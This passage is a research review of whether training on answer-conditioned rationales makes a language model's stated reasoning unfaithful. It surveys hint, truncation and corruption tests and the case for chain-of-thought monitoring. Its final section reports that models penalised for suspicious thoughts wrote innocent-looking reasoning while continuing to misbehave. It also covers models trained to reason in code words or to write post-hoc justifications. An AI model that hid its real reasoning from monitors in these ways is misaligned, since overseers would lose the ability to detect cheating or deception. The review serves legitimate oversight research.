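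The lab reports that this raised the ArenaHard score by 16% with no loss of reasoning ability, and that the data worked much better than data from rejection sampling. About 40% of the training mixture at that stage was mathematics and other subject reasoning. This makes it more plausible that the collapse on AIME came partly from what Peng and colleagues' data left out. The 16% gain reflects both the better responses and the reconstructed reasoning, so the rationales' separate contribution is unknown.

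### Writing forward with criticism

A developer can also avoid working backward. In *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model drafts a response and another judges it against criteria written for that query. The first model turns the criticism into its own thinking and revises the draft, and the method keeps only revisions that score higher. The reasoning then records changes that the judge scored as improvements, instead of explaining a finished text.

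Qwen3-8B scored 71.8 on WritingBench before training and 80.7 after fine-tuning on 3,000 of these examples. In the same comparison, an 8B model trained on reverse-engineered reasoning scored 73.1. The models had different starting points and training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the reasoning's direction alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering improves writing very little. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8, but its AIME 2025 score rose from 20.9% to 67.3%. A student can therefore learn poor reasoning habits from open-ended data without its writing scores changing much, which is a good reason to test it on mathematics as well.

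## Whether answer-conditioned training makes stated reasoning unfaithful

A student's accuracy reveals little about whether its written reasoning has anything to do with how it reaches its answers. It is easy to run together three claims about answer-conditioned rationalisation:

- The generator's rationale is post-hoc, because its prompt supplied the answer.
- The student imitates the style of such rationales.
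- The student's own stated reasoning no longer drives its answers.

The generator's rationale is post-hoc by construction, since the generator is given the answer first. There is also good evidence that the student imitates these rationales. Lee and colleagues' answer-conditioned student tended to state its answer early even though its prompt contained only the question. But neither fact shows that the student's answers no longer depend on its reasoning, because a student can copy the confident manner of a justification and still rely on the steps it writes to reach its answer.

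The difference matters because a developer can have a person or a second model check the reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found such checks can work far better than watching the model's actions alone. They fail if the model settles on an answer in some other way and then writes a plausible justification.

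In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to ensure that STaR's rationales reflect the model's internal processing, so a model might write unbiased rationales while choosing its answers in a biased way. They also expected rationalisation to make bias in a dataset worse, because it draws out biased answers the model might not have reached unaided.

### How researchers test faithfulness

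No test observes the cause of an answer directly. Researchers instead change the prompt or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues put a **hidden hint** in the prompt. They reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". This pattern strongly influenced the models' explanations, which systematically failed to mention it.

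In a newer version, from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the prompt begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and names an option the model had not chosen. The test counts only the questions on which the model switches to that option, and a judge model checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that reasoning models also leave out part of what decides their answers.

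A model's stated reasoning might still affect its answer even if it doesn't mention a hint. The hint might draw the model's attention to an option, and the model might then choose it for the reasons it writes down. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

**Truncation and added mistakes** are tests that alter the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a question about what percentage of people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The team then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and had it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although the correct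 7.2% was slightly closer. Changing the reasoning had therefore changed the answer.

In the truncation test, the team cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gave its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences did not determine it. Having the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

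Lanham and colleagues warn that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, since it could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that optimising a model for one faithfulness test doesn't consistently improve its results on others.

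### A model trained to reason after the fact

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues deliberately built a model whose reasoning was post-hoc so they could try their tests on a known case. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate with the fewest swaps, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area of 1s in a grid. A different model, Qwen3-4B, scored below 20% on these puzzles without written reasoning and above 90% with it.

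The team trained an ordinary version and a post-hoc version on the same 5,000 worked solutions per puzzle. For the post-hoc version, they added the correct answer to the question and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. This is almost the reverse of what STaR does when it rescues a failed problem:

| Training set | Answer in the student's training prompt | Answer visible to the writer of the rationale |
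|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | No | No |
| Deliberately post-hoc version | Yes | No |
| STaR's rescued rationales | No | Yes |

Their main measure, necessity, compares the probability *p* of the model's answer after its reasoning with the probability *p*₀ of the same answer when the prompt forbids reasoning:

(log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀)

The score is 0.91 if the reasoning raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and zero if it makes no difference. A high score can be misleading because the formula depends on the ratio of the logarithms of the two probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 gives 0.82, even though the reasoning was hardly needed.

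Two other measures reword the reasoning or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle. The team tested them on two models, one trained to reason in code words, such as "plankton" for 0, and one trained to write irrelevant reasoning before a correct answer. Each measure broadly detected the fault it was designed for, though some signals faded or appeared only late in training.

On all three puzzles, the post-hoc model's necessity score fell during training relative to the ordinary model's. But the post-hoc model still had the answer in its prompt during the test, even when it was told not to reason, so it could copy the answer instead of deriving it. The experiment achieved its purpose of showing that the necessity measure can detect post-hoc reasoning, but it didn't test a student whose training and test prompts contain only the question.

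*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information passing from the prompt to the reasoning and from there to the answer. When the prompt contains the answer, a model can give that answer without relying on its reasoning, and the post-hoc model's training examples rewarded it for doing so without saying so. STaR's rescued examples can't teach this directly, because the student's prompt doesn't contain the answer.

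Some variants of rationalisation do allow the shortcut, including the STaR runs that kept a few hints in the training data. RAVR also trains a model with the answer in its prompt, alongside its answer-blind training, so the result for the post-hoc model may be more relevant there.

A student that isn't given the answer can only rationalise one it already has, whether from memory, a guess or a calculation it doesn't write down. On puzzles this hard it usually won't have a correct one, so bad training would be more likely to produce wrong answers than right answers with unnecessary reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, a student could stay accurate while its reasoning became less faithful.

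### Students that never see the answer

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an older paper but the closest test of such students. Its teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, was given questions with their correct answers and wrote rationales. Its student, a 3-billion-parameter T5, then learned to write a rationale and an answer from the question alone, as in STaR.

Many of the teacher model's rationales did not explain the answer. When asked why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote that the back is part of the body and not a fruit. On one set of yes-or-no questions, human judges found that only 48% of its rationales supported the answer. The team worried that a student model trained on such text would learn to treat the rationale and the answer as unrelated.

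Their remedy was to make the teacher rely on the answer more. At each position, they raised the score of a possible next token *t* by

log [*p*(*t* | question, correct answer) / *p*(*t* | question, wrong answer)]

which favours words that are more likely when the teacher sees the correct answer. The strawberry rationale now said that a person needs their spine for support and could not pick strawberries with back pain. The share of rationales that supported the answer rose to 63%.

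Students trained on the improved rationales were generally more faithful. Their rationales helped another model more in predicting their answers, and their accuracy fell further when the team replaced half the words in those rationales at random. The same change lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human-written rationales by as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so its answers depended little on its reasoning.

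This is evidence against a simple version of the third claim, that a student's answers stop depending on its reasoning if it trains on any rationale written with knowledge of the answer. The content of the rationale seems to matter more. The team improved faithfulness further by having the teacher also argue for wrong answers and training the student to give whichever answer the rationale supported. Accuracy stayed about the same.

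The *SCOTT* experiment did not train a student by rejection sampling, so it can't show which method is better. Its models were small, and its questions were all multiple-choice or yes-or-no. Both measures may give a rationale a higher score just for stating its conclusion, as "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries" does.

### When a test measures where the answer appears

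*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how large that problem can be. Many corruption tests replace some steps of a finished solution with wrong ones and ask a model for the answer. On GSM8K, corrupting the last third of the steps lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 points when those steps included a line such as "The answer is 24", but by just 4 points when Garcia removed only that line. This suggests that most of the drop came from the answer line rather than the reasoning in the late steps.

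Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with these results for the same model:

| Reasoning in the prompt | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

When the model read a finished solution, it mostly repeated the answer stated in the last line, whatever the reasoning before it. But it worked towards an answer as it wrote its own solutions. When Garcia stopped it after the first step and asked for an answer, it was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the complete solution.

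The effect depends on the model. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B, the main student in Lee and colleagues' experiment, followed the wrong answer 73% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time.

Lanham and colleagues' mistake test is less exposed to this problem because the model rewrites everything after the mistake, including the answer line. Truncation is more exposed, especially when a rationale starts with its answer. Even a model given only the first sentence then has the answer, so the test will classify everything after it as post-hoc. Corrupting a later step may also have little effect if the answer above it is intact. A truncation test could therefore rate an answer-conditioned student as less faithful than an answer-blind one only because its answers appear earlier.

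A model doesn't always follow an early answer, however. Garcia moved a wrong answer from the end of the solution to a line of context before the question. Qwen2.5-7B then followed it only 2% of the time, compared with 59% when it came at the end. Repeating this with an answer-conditioned student would be informative. If that student followed the early answer despite correct working below it, the training would have changed more than its style.

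A fair comparison of the two kinds of student would require deleting every explicit statement of the answer before corrupting the steps. But that deletion can lower accuracy by itself. Replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27% before Garcia corrupted anything.

### Rejection sampling does not select for faithfulness

Rejection sampling keeps the answer out of the generator's prompt, but its filter does nothing to remove post-hoc reasoning behind a correct answer.

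Ley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own reasoning, with and without the wrong answers. They measured faithfulness by truncating the reasoning, and a higher score means the answer depends more on the later steps.

| Training data | Algebra problems | Logic questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| All answers | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
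| Correct answers only | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Filtering by correctness made no consistent difference to these scores, most of which have an uncertainty of about 0.03. Selecting the most faithful rationales for training did not reliably help either.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured faithfulness differently in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They used a strong language model to identify which earlier steps each step logically needs, then estimated how much the tested model depends on those steps and how much on the rest of the earlier text. The unfaithfulness score is the percentage of the total dependence that is on the rest.

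One round of standard rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 75.7% to 78.2%, but also raised its unfaithfulness score from 17.3% to 19.8%. On the harder Omni-MATH-2, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.9% and unfaithfulness stayed at about 22%. Correct answers and faithful reasoning showed no consistent link across models and tasks, so filtering for correct answers does little to select for faithful reasoning.

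The increase on MATH is modest and comes from one round of training. The fine-tuning results also use a score for the whole response, which could miss the kind of dependence that answer-conditioned training might cause. When the team gave a larger Qwen model an answer, told it that an expert agreed and asked it not to mention this, unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, but the whole-response score did not rise.

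A model trained on final answers can still depend on its stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 leading models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, removing a step changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. The paper attributes this to that training, but the models differ in many other ways, and a removed step may itself have stated the answer.

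### What overseers can conclude

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to directly compare the faithfulness of students trained by the two methods. Lee and colleagues compared their students' accuracy and where they stated their answers, but did not alter their reasoning. These matched students would be well suited to such a test. Researchers could give both students the question alone, insert a mistake early in each student's reasoning and let that student write the rest. They could also compare how often each student gives the same answer without reasoning, and how often each follows a hint without mentioning it.

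Until someone does this, an overseer has no good reason to assume that either kind of student reasons faithfully. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues suggest running their measures repeatedly during training, because signs of different faults appear at different times. They also cite 2025 warnings from the evaluation organisation METR and others that written reasoning may be reliable only on tasks that a model can't do without it. A rationale for a difficult calculation therefore deserves more trust than one for a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly without reasoning.

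Cleaning up the text cannot replace such tests. The OpenAI research that found monitoring effective also found that penalising suspicious thoughts during training led models to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. Discarding rationales that mention the supplied answer also selects reasoning by how it looks, though in a milder form.
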